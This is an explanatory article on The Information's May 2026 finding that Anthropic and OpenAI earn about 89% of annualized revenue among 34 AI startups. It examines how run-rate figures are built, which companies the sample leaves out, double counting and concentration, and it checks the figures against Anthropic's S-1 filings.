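# The Information's May 2026 analysis of AI startup revenue and the 89% share of Anthropic and OpenAI

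## What the analysis found

On 17 May 2026, The Information, an American subscription publication that covers the technology business, published an analysis of AI startup revenue by its reporters Amir Efrati and Stephanie Palazzolo. They added up the sales of 34 leading startups that sell either AI applications or access to the models that power them, and the total came to nearly $80 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for about 89% of that.

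The article is paywalled, but anyone can read its headline, byline and first paragraph. Palazzolo went through the main numbers the next day on The Information's video show, in the episode *BlackRock Weighs $10B Investment in SpaceX IPO, Microsoft’s GitHub Alarm* (2026). Most of the other details in circulation come from other outlets' summaries, which do not always agree. The revenue figure that Efrati and Palazzolo used for each of the 34 companies is not public.

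### What the companies sell

Anthropic and OpenAI are model developers, companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Part of their revenue comes from subscriptions, which people or their employers buy at a fixed monthly price. Much of the rest comes from other software makers, who connect their products to a model over the internet and pay by the token, a small piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. These customers pay for both the tokens their software sends and the tokens the model produces in reply, so summarising a two-hundred-page contract costs far more than answering a one-line question. Token sales therefore rise and fall with use, while subscribers on a fixed plan pay the same each month however much they use it.

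An older article in The Information reported that nearly all of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, while most of Anthropic's came from developers who bought access to its models. That difference has since narrowed. The Information reported that OpenAI's growth in the first quarter of 2026 came partly from its software-writing agent Codex, sales to businesses, and a trial of advertising in ChatGPT.

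The best-known of the other 32 are application startups, which sell products built on AI models, often bought from other companies. One of them, Cursor, sells a coding tool and pays Anthropic and OpenAI to use their models while competing with both. Another application startup, Genspark, may or may not be among the 34. Its software drafts slide decks, documents and spreadsheets by passing each task to one of more than 70 models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its co-founder Wen Sang told The Information that sales had grown from zero to an annual rate of $250 million within twelve months, and that application companies were paying a premium to the leading model developers.

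### Annualized and booked revenue

The $80 billion is annualized revenue, which means sales over a recent short period scaled up to a full year. It is also called run rate or, loosely, annual recurring revenue (ARR). Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, in *Anthropic’s Claude Drives Strong Revenue Growth While Powering ‘Manus’ Sensation*, define it as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. They put Anthropic at $1.4 billion in early 2025, when the company was taking in a little over $115 million a month. Booked revenue, by contrast, is the amount a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended, such as a quarter.

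The two measures give similar results for a company with steady sales but can differ widely for one that is growing fast. In the spring of 2026, the two leaders ranked differently depending on which measure was used. Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $30 billion in early April, more than double its mid-February level, Martin Peers wrote in The Information. OpenAI had said a week earlier that it was bringing in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Yet OpenAI generated about $5.7 billion from January to March, nearly $1 billion more than Anthropic, according to two people who spoke to The Information.

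Both rankings can be right because the quarter's total includes January and February, when Anthropic was a much smaller business, while the annualized figure multiplies revenue from only the latest period. The 89% is a share of annualized revenue, so a company whose sales had just jumped counts for more than it would in a share of the past year's actual revenue. Efrati had made the general point in The Information a year earlier, when the same count stood at $15 billion, warning that this was "not the same as" $15 billion in actual revenue.

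### How reporters count private companies' sales

In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both private, so they did not have to publish quarterly accounts as companies listed on American exchanges do. Neither had yet made public an S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anyone who wanted a revenue total for the sector had to assemble it from company announcements, leaks and interviews.

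Efrati and Palazzolo drew on The Information's Generative AI Database, which is continuously updated. The publication introduced it on 1 June 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Five months later, Akash Pasricha wrote in The Information that the database covered about a hundred companies and included each one's backers, revenue, AI model and cloud providers. It now covers more than 700 companies, which together have raised over $187 billion. The Information says the data comes from its own reporting, founders, investors and PitchBook, a firm that sells information on private markets. Founders and investors know their companies' figures, but they also have an interest in those figures looking large.

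The evidence for a single figure can be thin. Muppidi's *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* took the $25 billion figure, for February 2026, from one unnamed person familiar with it. A second person helped confirm the figure of $21.4 billion for the end of 2025. Some weeks later, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized. Rounding may well explain the difference, but readers have no accounts to check it against.

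Peers thought this state of affairs was "getting old" and wanted both companies to go public soon so that investors would get proper disclosure. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, wrote that in his experience, figures leaked to the press hardly ever match those that companies publish under scrutiny from regulators and public investors. OpenAI became an example in October, when Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put its annualized revenue at $50 billion rather than the roughly $70 billion reported earlier. The $20 billion difference is more than twice what all 32 smaller startups in the May analysis were earning together.

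The May total is an estimate that journalists built from sources of uneven quality, so small changes in it are less reliable than large ones. It still has some value because Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of it, and reporters follow those two more closely than any other private AI companies.

### The findings

The total was $6.6 billion a month, up 112% in six months. That growth rate implies annualized revenue of a little over $37 billion in November 2025. Efrati's count in The Information for May 2025 was $1.25 billion, so monthly sales had risen more than fivefold in a year, if the two lists of companies are comparable. Growth did not slow afterwards. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, put the annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI alone at $105 billion by late August, up from $30 billion at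 the start of the year.

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share, at roughly 89%, was 4.5 percentage points higher than six months earlier. That is consistent with an account of an earlier instalment of the series by the Korean outlet DigitalToday, which gives them nearly 85%. In the May 2025 count, OpenAI had $10 billion and Anthropic $3 billion out of a total just over $15 billion, or about 87%. Their share therefore seems to have dipped during 2025 and then recovered to slightly above its old level.

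The division between them had changed far more. A year earlier, OpenAI had two-thirds of the total. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports that Anthropic had about half by May 2026, having recently passed OpenAI because of its AI for coding and other white-collar work. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* also attributes Anthropic's lead largely to coding tools.

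Reporters disagree about when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Peers inferred from the April announcements that it had already happened. Albergotti argued the same week that it had not, because the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. There was less doubt by 26 May, when Efrati and Sri Muppidi estimated in The Information that Anthropic was probably generating at least 35% more revenue than OpenAI.

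Three of the remaining 32 startups had crossed $500 million in annualized revenue since December. Chi-gyu Hwang, also of DigitalToday, and MediaPost identify them as Perplexity, which runs an AI search service; ElevenLabs, which generates synthetic voices; and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cursor was already above that level. Revenue of $500 million is about 0.6% of the $80 billion.

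Efrati and Palazzolo attached two cautions to their figures. The first is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue includes money they pass on to partners under revenue shares, contracts that give a partner a fixed part of a company's sales. Anthropic pays cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which resell its models to their own customers, and OpenAI pays Microsoft. MediaPost calls the leaders' figures "somewhat inflated" for this reason. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) explains that the two companies' figures are not inflated equally, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

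The other caution, which Palazzolo explained on the video show, is that the total counts some money twice. Many of the application startups in the group are customers of the model developers. When someone pays Cursor and Cursor pays Anthropic for the model, part of that money counts as revenue for both companies. Palazzolo called this "double countingish", which seems fair because each company did make the sale, but the sum overstates what customers outside the group spent.

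### What comes only from other outlets

The article's free paragraph gives the number of startups, their combined revenue and its growth. Palazzolo confirmed the 89%, the 4.5-point rise and the double counting in person. MT Newswires' *OpenAI, Anthropic's Share of AI Startup Revenues Grows to 89%* (2026) repeats the main figures and adds that neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. Readers without a subscription depend on MediaPost, Hwang and The Decoder for Anthropic's half of the total, the three startups that crossed $500 million, the caution about revenue shares and the list of companies left out.

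The summaries agree on most of these points, which is good evidence that they reproduce the original faithfully, but they differ in two places. Hwang and The Decoder write that OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030. MediaPost writes that the payments continue through 2030, possibly with a cap of $38 billion, but describes the 20% rate as a past one.

The accounts also disagree about the position of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm. Hwang and The Decoder count it among the investors who expect most of the value in AI to go to model developers. MediaPost cites Sequoia's own principles for the opposite view, that lasting value lies with applications. MediaPost seems to have added that passage from another source, so Hwang and The Decoder probably reflect what Efrati and Palazzolo wrote more accurately.

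### What the figure leaves open

The 89% share depends on which companies the analysis includes. Efrati and Palazzolo left out startups that rent out AI servers and public companies such as Google and Microsoft, which sell a great deal of AI. The share also depends on what counts as revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI treat partner sales differently, application startups pay them part of their income, and an annual figure can be based on one strong month.

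Palazzolo took the 89% share as evidence that much of the value in AI will go to the companies that train the models, and as a bad sign for those that build on top of them. Even if every number behind it is right, the share could also reflect a single spring in which one company's coding tools sold extraordinarily well.

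## Which companies are counted and how the shares work out

The 89% is a share of a narrow group that, Hwang reports, excludes listed companies and startups that rent out servers with Nvidia chips. Counting more companies would lower Anthropic and OpenAI's share by an amount that depends mainly on which companies are added.

### Who is in and who is out

Public accounts of the article name only six of the 34 companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor, Cognition, ElevenLabs and Perplexity. The previous edition of the count, from around the start of 2026, gives some idea of who the others might be. According to DigitalToday, the ten largest companies in that edition were the same six plus Midjourney (images), Suno (music), Lovable (software built from a written description) and xAI, the model developer that Elon Musk founded. Those ten had 94% of the revenue, so counting 50 companies instead of 34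 would hardly change the total.

It makes sense to leave out the server-rental startups because their customers are often the model developers. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* of a podcast interview, Azeem Azhar, who founded the research newsletter Exponential View, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most common of these customers. When Anthropic rents servers, it pays largely with money from its own customers or investors. Counting the revenue of both Anthropic and the startup it rents from would therefore count the customers' money twice.

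That argument does not work for listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, which sell the same kinds of product as the startups, often to the same customers. Efrati and Palazzolo did describe what they left out, and MediaPost gives the details. Microsoft has earned at least $6 billion in actual revenue from its Copilot apps, which run partly on OpenAI models that Microsoft uses for free. Google sells its Gemini models and puts Gemini features into its business software. AI answers also appear to have helped its search engine and therefore its advertising. A dozen large software firms, including Salesforce and ServiceNow, are together on course to earn billions of dollars a year from AI features and agents. Those firms are also major customers of Anthropic and OpenAI.

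Adding Copilot's $6 billion to the $80 billion would lower the leaders' share from 89% to about 83%. This estimate is rough because MediaPost does not give the period in which Microsoft earned the money, and actual revenue is not directly comparable to annualized revenue. Google's omission is a larger gap, since it trains models that compete directly with Claude and ChatGPT, but outsiders cannot easily separate its AI revenue from its search and cloud revenue.

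It is unclear from the published rules whether xAI was still in the sample in May. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought it on 2 February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion, according to PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026). SpaceX did not go public until June (S&P Global, 2026), so on 17 May xAI was part of a private company but no longer a startup with its own financial accounts. No public account of the article mentions a Chinese model developer.

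Adding any model developers missing from the sample would not change the 89% by much. You and Bye write that every dedicated model developer besides Anthropic and OpenAI, including the Chinese companies, the French company Mistral, and xAI before its sale, had annualized revenue below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026. Adding one missing company with a full $1 billion would lower the leaders' share to 88%, and adding five would lower it to 84%.

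### The position six months earlier

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the companies' revenue six months earlier. Dividing $80 billion by 2.12 gives a total of about $37.7 billion, and subtracting 4.5 percentage points from 89% gives Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share, 84.5%. Multiplying each total by the matching share gives the amounts below. Of the figures below, only the $80 billion and the 112% come from The Information, and the growth rates are calculated from unrounded amounts.

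| | Six months earlier | May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $31.9 billion | $71.2 billion | 123% |
| The other 32 startups | $5.8 billion | $8.8 billion | 50% |
| All 34 companies | $37.7 billion | $80 billion | 112% |

The smaller startups grew by about 50% in six months, a pace that would more than double their revenue in a year. They still lost share because Anthropic and OpenAI grew more than twice as fast, from a base that was already five times as large. Those two companies accounted for about $39.3 billion, or 93%, of the $42.3 billion that the group added.

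The inputs to these results are rounded, but the rounding of the total makes little difference. Twelve times $6.6 billion is $79.2 billion, and using that figure instead of $80 billion lowers the combined amount for Anthropic and OpenAI by about $0.7 billion and the amount for the other companies by about $0.1 billion. The growth rates don't change, because the earlier and later amounts are both calculated from the same total, which cancels out.

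Rounding in the shares matters more, at least for the smaller companies. "About 89%" could mean anything from 88.5% to 89.5%. Half a percentage point of the total is small relative to the leaders' revenue, but it is nearly 5% of what the other 32 companies earn. Those companies' revenue grew by 52% if the leaders' true share was 88.5%, and by 48% if it was 89.5%. Allowing for rounding in the 112% and the 4.5 points as well, the range is roughly 48% to 53%, and their combined revenue could be from $8.3 billion to $9.2 billion. The leaders' growth stays within a percentage point of 123% in all these cases.

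A less visible problem is how Efrati and Palazzolo chose the companies. MT Newswires says the two leaders' share rose 4.5 points from their share "in the same group" six months earlier. Keeping the group fixed is sensible, since new arrivals would otherwise look like growth. But if the reporters chose the startups that were leading in May, the figures for both dates would leave out any company that had faded since the autumn. The 50% figure would then overstate how well application startups did in general. The choice of date would make little difference to Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have been on the list either way.

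The reconstruction agrees fairly well with outside estimates. You and Bye's estimate of $30 billion for the two leaders at the start of 2026 is slightly below the $31.9 billion the reconstruction implies for a month or more earlier. Two companies growing this fast cannot have shrunk over the winter, so either the estimates differ a little or the comparison really starts nearer the end of December. You and Bye also estimate about $55 billion for the end of March, and the $71.2 billion implied for May falls between that and their late-August figure.

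### Anthropic and OpenAI separately

MediaPost reports that Anthropic has "about half" of the total, which implies about $40 billion. Subtracting that from the two companies' combined $71.2 billion leaves about $31 billion for OpenAI, or 39% of the total. Both implied figures are fairly rough. If "about half" means anything from 48% to 52%, Anthropic's figure could be up to $1.6 billion higher or lower, and OpenAI's would change by the same amount in the opposite direction.

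Other reports from around that time support the OpenAI figure better than the Anthropic one. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote that OpenAI had apparently passed $30 billion recently. The implied $40 billion for Anthropic is clearly below two other figures. S&P Global gives $44 billion by mid-May, and Evans cites Anthropic's announcement that it had passed $47 billion during the month.

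The most likely explanation is that the database was a few weeks behind. Anthropic had reported $30 billion in April, so it must have passed $40 billion on the way to $47 billion, and at that rate of growth a figure from late April would have been out of date by the time the article appeared. Using $47 billion for Anthropic, $30 billion for OpenAI and $8.8 billion for everyone else raises the leaders' combined share only from 89% to 90%. Their individual shares change more, to about 55% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. Part of that gap arises because the two companies account for sales through cloud providers differently.

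### How concentrated the group is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A market with only one company scores 100 squared, or 10,000, while a market with a hundred companies of equal size scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so two leaders with the same combined share produce a higher index when their split is lopsided than when it is even.

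Squaring Anthropic's 50% share and OpenAI's 39% share gives 2,500 and 1,521, which add up to 4,021. The other 32 companies add little to the index. If they were all the same size, each would have about a third of one percent and together they would add 4 points. If one of them had the entire 11%, it would add 121. The index is therefore a little over 4,000, about the same as for two and a half equal companies. The more recent split of 55% and 35% gives about 4,200.

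In The Information's count for May 2025, OpenAI had two-thirds of the revenue and Anthropic about a fifth, which gives a concentration index of roughly 4,800, higher than in May 2026. By this measure the group became less concentrated over the year, even though the two leaders' combined share rose slightly, because they were now comparable in size. A customer who was unhappy with one therefore had a more substantial alternative in the other.

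An index of 4,000 would attract attention in a competition case. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. However, the 34 startups are not a market in the sense the guidelines use. Competition authorities usually start with a product and ask what its buyers would switch to if the price went up. The market consists of that product and those substitutes, whoever makes them.

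The sample does badly by that standard. It includes both ElevenLabs and Cognition, though a customer who needs a synthetic voice can't use a coding agent instead. It leaves out Google, even though a business that no longer wants to pay for Claude could well switch to Gemini. That business could also switch to a model that anyone can download. Azhar gives Shopify, Airbnb and Coinbase as examples of the sort of company that moves most of its work to such models, but he adds that these are unusually sophisticated buyers and that most large companies are nothing like them. A free model may earn its developer very little and still limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge, and revenue shares don't measure that effect.

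The sample also includes both suppliers and their customers. Cursor buys from Anthropic and competes with it, and there is no good way to count such a company when calculating market share. The index measures how unevenly revenue is spread across a list that two journalists drew up for other purposes. It cannot show whether Anthropic or OpenAI could raise its prices without losing customers.

### The same dollar counted twice

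The double counting that Palazzolo described grows with the amount that application startups spend on models. Suppose a programmer pays an application startup $100 for a coding tool, and the startup spends $50 of that on access to Claude. The startup records $100 in revenue and Anthropic records $50. Both figures are correct, but they add up to $150 when the programmer paid only $100.

The startups' spending on models is not public, so an estimate for the whole group needs an assumption. If the 32 smaller companies paid half of their $8.8 billion in revenue to Anthropic and OpenAI, $4.4 billion would be counted twice, and removing the duplicate would reduce the total from $80 billion to $75.6 billion.

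The leaders' share depends on which companies get credit for the $4.4 billion. Crediting it to the companies that end up with the money leaves the leaders' revenue at $71.2 billion but shrinks the total, so their share rises to 94%. Crediting it to the companies that made the sale to the outside customer reduces the leaders' revenue to $66.8 billion, and their share falls slightly, to 88%.

The first method shows where the money goes, and the second shows whom customers choose to buy from. Under the second, the leaders' share hardly depends on how much the smaller startups are assumed to pay them. Even if the smaller startups paid the leaders every dollar they earned, the leaders would still have close to 88% of sales to outside customers. Double counting therefore inflates the total, by up to about an eighth in that extreme case, but it does not explain why the leaders' share is so large.

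Some payments are counted only once. These include what startups pay Google for its models, because Google is outside the sample, and what Salesforce and ServiceNow, which are also outside it, pay Anthropic and OpenAI. A startup can also use investors' money to spend more on models than it earns from customers. If the coding startup in the example spent $120 on Claude for every $100 it earned, the extra $20 would still be revenue for Anthropic, although no user of the coding tool had paid it.

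*AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, traces a loop of this kind. The investment firm Coatue co-led a $2.3 billion funding round for Cursor's parent company in November 2025 and a $30 billion round for Anthropic three months later. Cursor's spending on Claude adds to Anthropic's revenue, which supports the value of Coatue's stake in Anthropic. The article does not show how much of that spending came from investors rather than from subscribers. Cursor had more than $1 billion a year in sales by the time of the previous count, so it did not have to rely on investors alone to pay for Claude.

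### A wider count

Exponential View has the broadest estimate that tries to remove double counting. It puts the whole market for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or software) at nearly $200 billion a year, as cited by You and Bye in August. The $105 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI were earning is about 53% of that total, compared with their 89% share of startup revenue.

Azhar said in the interview that his team assessed about a thousand companies that claim to be in generative AI, using leaks and public filings where they could, and gave each figure a confidence rating. They then built financial models of the main model developers and of the AI hosting businesses inside Microsoft, Google and Amazon to work out how much of its revenue each company passed on to suppliers. They checked the result against what is known about chip purchases, electricity use and the efficiency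 of the models. The total for the twelve months to June 2026 was $110 billion. Annualizing June alone gave $175 billion, and the later figure of nearly $200 billion follows on from that annualized figure.

This method is more thorough than adding up the revenue of 34 companies, but Azhar said it was not the work of auditors. His team's earlier forecasts were too low, mostly because Anthropic did better than they expected.

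The 53% is also less precise than it looks and is best read as roughly half. The two amounts do not measure quite the same thing. Exponential View's total leaves out China, which makes the leaders' share larger than it would be worldwide. But the total also includes what OpenAI, Anthropic and others pay cloud companies for computing power to train new models, which makes the leaders' share smaller because this spending is not part of their revenue. Their $105 billion still contains money that they pass on to others. The share also depends on the dates used, since Evans's figures for May add up to $77 billion, only 44% of the June estimate.

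Exponential View has also estimated what each kind of company keeps after paying its suppliers. The economist Brad DeLong summarizes the figures for the first quarter of 2026 in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. Customers spent $30 billion, of which $22.5 billion went to data centre operators, $5 billion to model developers and $2.5 billion to application providers. Efrati and Palazzolo count only the last two kinds of company. Model developers kept twice as much as application providers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have eight times the combined revenue of the other 32 startups. The groups do not match exactly, since Exponential View puts Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok with the model developers, and Azhar describes ChatGPT as an application. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the leaders' advantage in sales goes to data centre operators.

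Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share depends on which total is used. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025 that differ by a factor of about 40. The investment firm Menlo Ventures counted $37 billion that American businesses spent on generative AI. The annualized revenue that sellers had disclosed totaled $100 billion to $135 billion worldwide. The research firm IDC put AI solutions at $307 billion, and its competitor Gartner put AI spending of every kind at $1.478 trillion. The $30 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI were earning at the end of that year is 81% of the smallest figure and 2% of the largest. Neither percentage is very informative, because the $30 billion includes consumer subscriptions and sales outside the United States, which Menlo left out, and Gartner's total includes a great deal that neither company sells.

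## How recent sales are turned into an annual figure

The $80 billion total depends on how each company converts a few weeks of sales into a yearly figure. No accounting standard covers the conversion, so each company chooses its own method. Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods matter most because the two companies account for 89% of the total.

### The formulas

In March 2026 Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service, described Anthropic's formula, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the passage. Anthropic takes its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies them by 13, and adds one month's subscription sales multiplied by 12. If usage brought in $3 billion over 28 days and subscriptions $500 million over a month, annualized revenue would be $39 billion plus $6 billion, or $45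 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the same definition in Anthropic's S-1.

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so the usage part covers almost exactly a year. Every 28-day period also has the same number of weekend days, unlike calendar months, which matters because offices use less software at weekends.

OpenAI's method is nearly the same. It multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, without treating subscriptions separately, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarizes Muppidi's March comparison of the two companies in *The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth*. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI hit $25B annualized revenue by February's end* quotes an earlier article by Muppidi that gave the multiplier as 12. Twelve four-week periods cover only 336 days, so multiplying by 12 would produce a figure about 8% lower from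 the same sales.

The later report is probably right. If OpenAI got its $25 billion figure by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, it was taking in about $2.1 billion per calendar month. If it multiplied by 12, it was taking in nearly $2.3 billion, which is less consistent with the $2 billion a month it announced some weeks later.

No public description of The Information's database explains how it treats companies that calculate annualized revenue in different ways. This hardly matters for the two leaders, because twelve calendar months and thirteen four-week periods differ by only about a day. It could matter more for the smaller startups, because some software companies count signed contracts that customers have not yet started paying for. If all 32 smaller startups had overstated their sales by a fifth, their combined $8.8 billion would fall to $7.3 billion, and the leaders' share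 would rise from 89% to about 91%.

### What growth does to the figure

Let S be a company's sales in the latest month, and suppose that sales grow by a fraction g every month. The annualized figure is 12S, whatever g is. Sales over the past twelve months, counting the latest one, are smaller, because each earlier month was smaller by a factor of 1 + g. Adding up the twelve months gives

S × (1 + g)/g × (1 − (1 + g)^−12).

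If the same growth continues, sales over the next twelve months will be

S × (1 + g)/g × ((1 + g)^12 − 1),

which is (1 + g)^12 times the past year's total. For any growing company the annualized figure lies somewhere between the two. The table shows how far apart they are for two companies that both had sales of $1 billion in the latest month.

| Monthly growth | Past twelve months | Annualized | Next twelve months |
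|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10.8 billion | $12 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 20% | $5.3 billion | $12 billion | $47.5 billion |

The annualized figure roughly matches the slow company's revenue in either year. For the fast-growing company, it is more than double the past year's revenue and about a quarter of the next year's if growth continues at the same pace, which few companies sustain for long.

Anthropic grew by roughly 20% a month in 2025, when its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in January to $9 billion in December. Under the formula, a company growing steadily at that rate and ending at $9 billion would have earned about $4 billion over the year. Anthropic's actual 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The actual figure was higher because growth was fastest in the first half of the year, which left more months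 with large sales.

The $9 billion figure was therefore off by a factor of almost two as a measure of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It would also have been much too low as a forecast for 2026, since the company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of that year, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

Annualizing recent sales also raises the combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI. If they and the other 32 startups had grown for a full year at the rates estimated for the six months to May, the two leaders would have had about 86% of the past twelve months' sales, roughly three percentage points less than their 89% share of annualized revenue. Efrati and Palazzolo used annualized revenue at both dates, so the choice of measure does not explain the 4.5-point rise they reported.

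### Why usage need not recur

The term annual recurring revenue comes from companies that sell software by subscription. If a thousand customers have each signed a one-year contract for $10,000, the seller can reasonably call the $10 million recurring, since the customers have promised to pay it. A customer that pays by the token has usually promised much less, and can send fewer requests next month or switch to a cheaper model.

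Kedrosky (2026) points out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Token prices have been falling, so a customer whose usage holds steady may pay less. Kedrosky also notes that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has to keep releasing models that people will pay a premium for, and Kedrosky thinks that will get harder as competing models become more alike.

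A single accident can inflate annualized revenue. In an anecdote that Willison repeats from Axios, an unnamed consultant said that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to set usage limits for its employees. Multiplying that month's spending by 12 adds $6 billion to annualized revenue, about an eighth of what Anthropic announced that May, even though the client presumably set limits afterwards.

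Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, lists several warnings that Anthropic gave about its run-rate figure in a November amendment to its S-1. Holidays can move the figure, it may include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage rules, and its growth will slow, possibly sharply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) adds that the figure comes from internal data that nobody outside the company has verified.

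So far, though, customers have mostly come back and spent more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900% as of 30 September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same customers had a year earlier. Ehsan also counts more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 950 a year before. With that many customers, one customer's mistake has less effect on revenue, though a general cut in AI budgets would still reduce it.

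The annualized figure can become a poor guide even while sales are growing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that quarterly revenue rose by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second, the first time on record that the increase was smaller than the one before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when rivals' models compared better with Claude, and mentions claims that usage is weaker in the summer.

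Cape Fear Advisors' estimates of the company's revenue next year vary widely with the assumed growth rate, though all start from the same annualized third-quarter revenue. If the third quarter's slowdown continues, the estimate is about $82 billion. Every growth rate that Cape Fear measured from the company's history gives at least $193 billion.

If sales fell, the annualized figure would overstate the coming year's revenue instead of understating it. A company with $12 billion of annualized revenue whose sales then dropped by 5% a month would take in $8.7 billion over the next twelve months, or 27% less.

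### The May figures against Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 confidentially on 1 June 2026 and made the document public on 26 October. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures. The company left its annualized revenue blank in both versions, then reported it on 10 November as about $81 billion as of the end of October.

These filings can be used to directly check the figures Anthropic had been announcing. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the average annual pace for that quarter, which should be close to the annualized figure for its middle month.

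| Quarter of 2026 | Filed revenue | Times four | Annualized revenue announced or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion | $19 billion at the end of February |
| April to June | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion during May |
| July to September | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September |

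The first row is the cleanest comparison because February 2026 had 28 days, so the usage part of the end-of-February figure covers only that month. In the last row, the $65 billion is a reported figure that You and Bye cite, and Ehsan calculated the $71 billion from the filing. The average for the quarter falls between them, as expected.

The May figure is slightly higher than even growth would produce. If sales had grown evenly from April to June at the rate implied by the two quarters, about 35% a month, May's sales would have been $3.7 billion, or $45 billion a year. Yet Anthropic's annual figure had passed $47 billion before the end of May. Growth may have been concentrated in April and early May. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* supports that explanation, since it puts the annual figure only just above $50 billion on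 1 June. Alternatively, the announced figure may have been a few percent higher than the accounts would show.

On the same assumption, April's sales come to about $33 billion a year. Efrati and Palazzolo's count implies roughly $40 billion for Anthropic, which falls between the April and May figures, as expected if their database was a few weeks behind.

Anthropic's earlier announcements can also be used to estimate its revenue for a whole quarter. The company put its annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of December, $14 billion on 12 February, $19 billion at the end of February and $30 billion on 6 April. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) found no company in any industry that had grown so quickly at that size. If each figure reflects the pace at the middle of the preceding 28 days, and growth was smooth in between, revenue for January to March was about $4.8 billion,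 compared with the filed amount of $4.731 billion. The close match is partly luck, because moving all the dates by a week would change the estimate by about 8%, but it rules out any large exaggeration in the announced figures.

These checks show that Anthropic applied its formula to actual sales, but not that those sales will continue. They also do not show how much of the money Anthropic keeps, because its revenue includes the cut that cloud partners take, and the announced and filed figures would agree however large that cut was. Rijo notes that the 2026 accounts are unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the document's accuracy.

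Nobody can yet run the same test on OpenAI because it has not published accounts. The nearest substitute is to multiply its reported first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion by four. This gives $22.8 billion, about 9% below the $25 billion annualized figure reported for February. Such a gap would not be alarming in a growing company's audited figures, but both of these numbers were leaked. Most of the other 32 startups have disclosed even less.

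### The dispute over Anthropic's announcements

Before the filing, some critics did not believe the announced figures at all. Their best evidence was a sworn statement that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, made on 9 March in a lawsuit against the US Department of Defense. Rao said the company's revenue had exceeded $5 billion "to date", shortly after Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $19 billion.

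Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry, converted each annualized revenue figure announced since January 2025 into monthly sales and added them up. The total came to about $6.66 billion by early March, according to flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* (2026), which concludes that the annualized figures were overstated by 25% to 35%. *Where's Ed* compares annualized revenue to a speedometer and total revenue to an odometer. If the speedometer shows 100 miles an hour for an hour but the odometer moves only 40 miles, one of them must be wrong.

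Kwok's column offered a simpler explanation, which latinodev and another user discussed in a forum thread that month. A person familiar with the matter had told Kwok that the $5 billion covered only 2023 to 2025. The S-1 figures Rijo reports are consistent with this. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, for a total of $5.012 billion.

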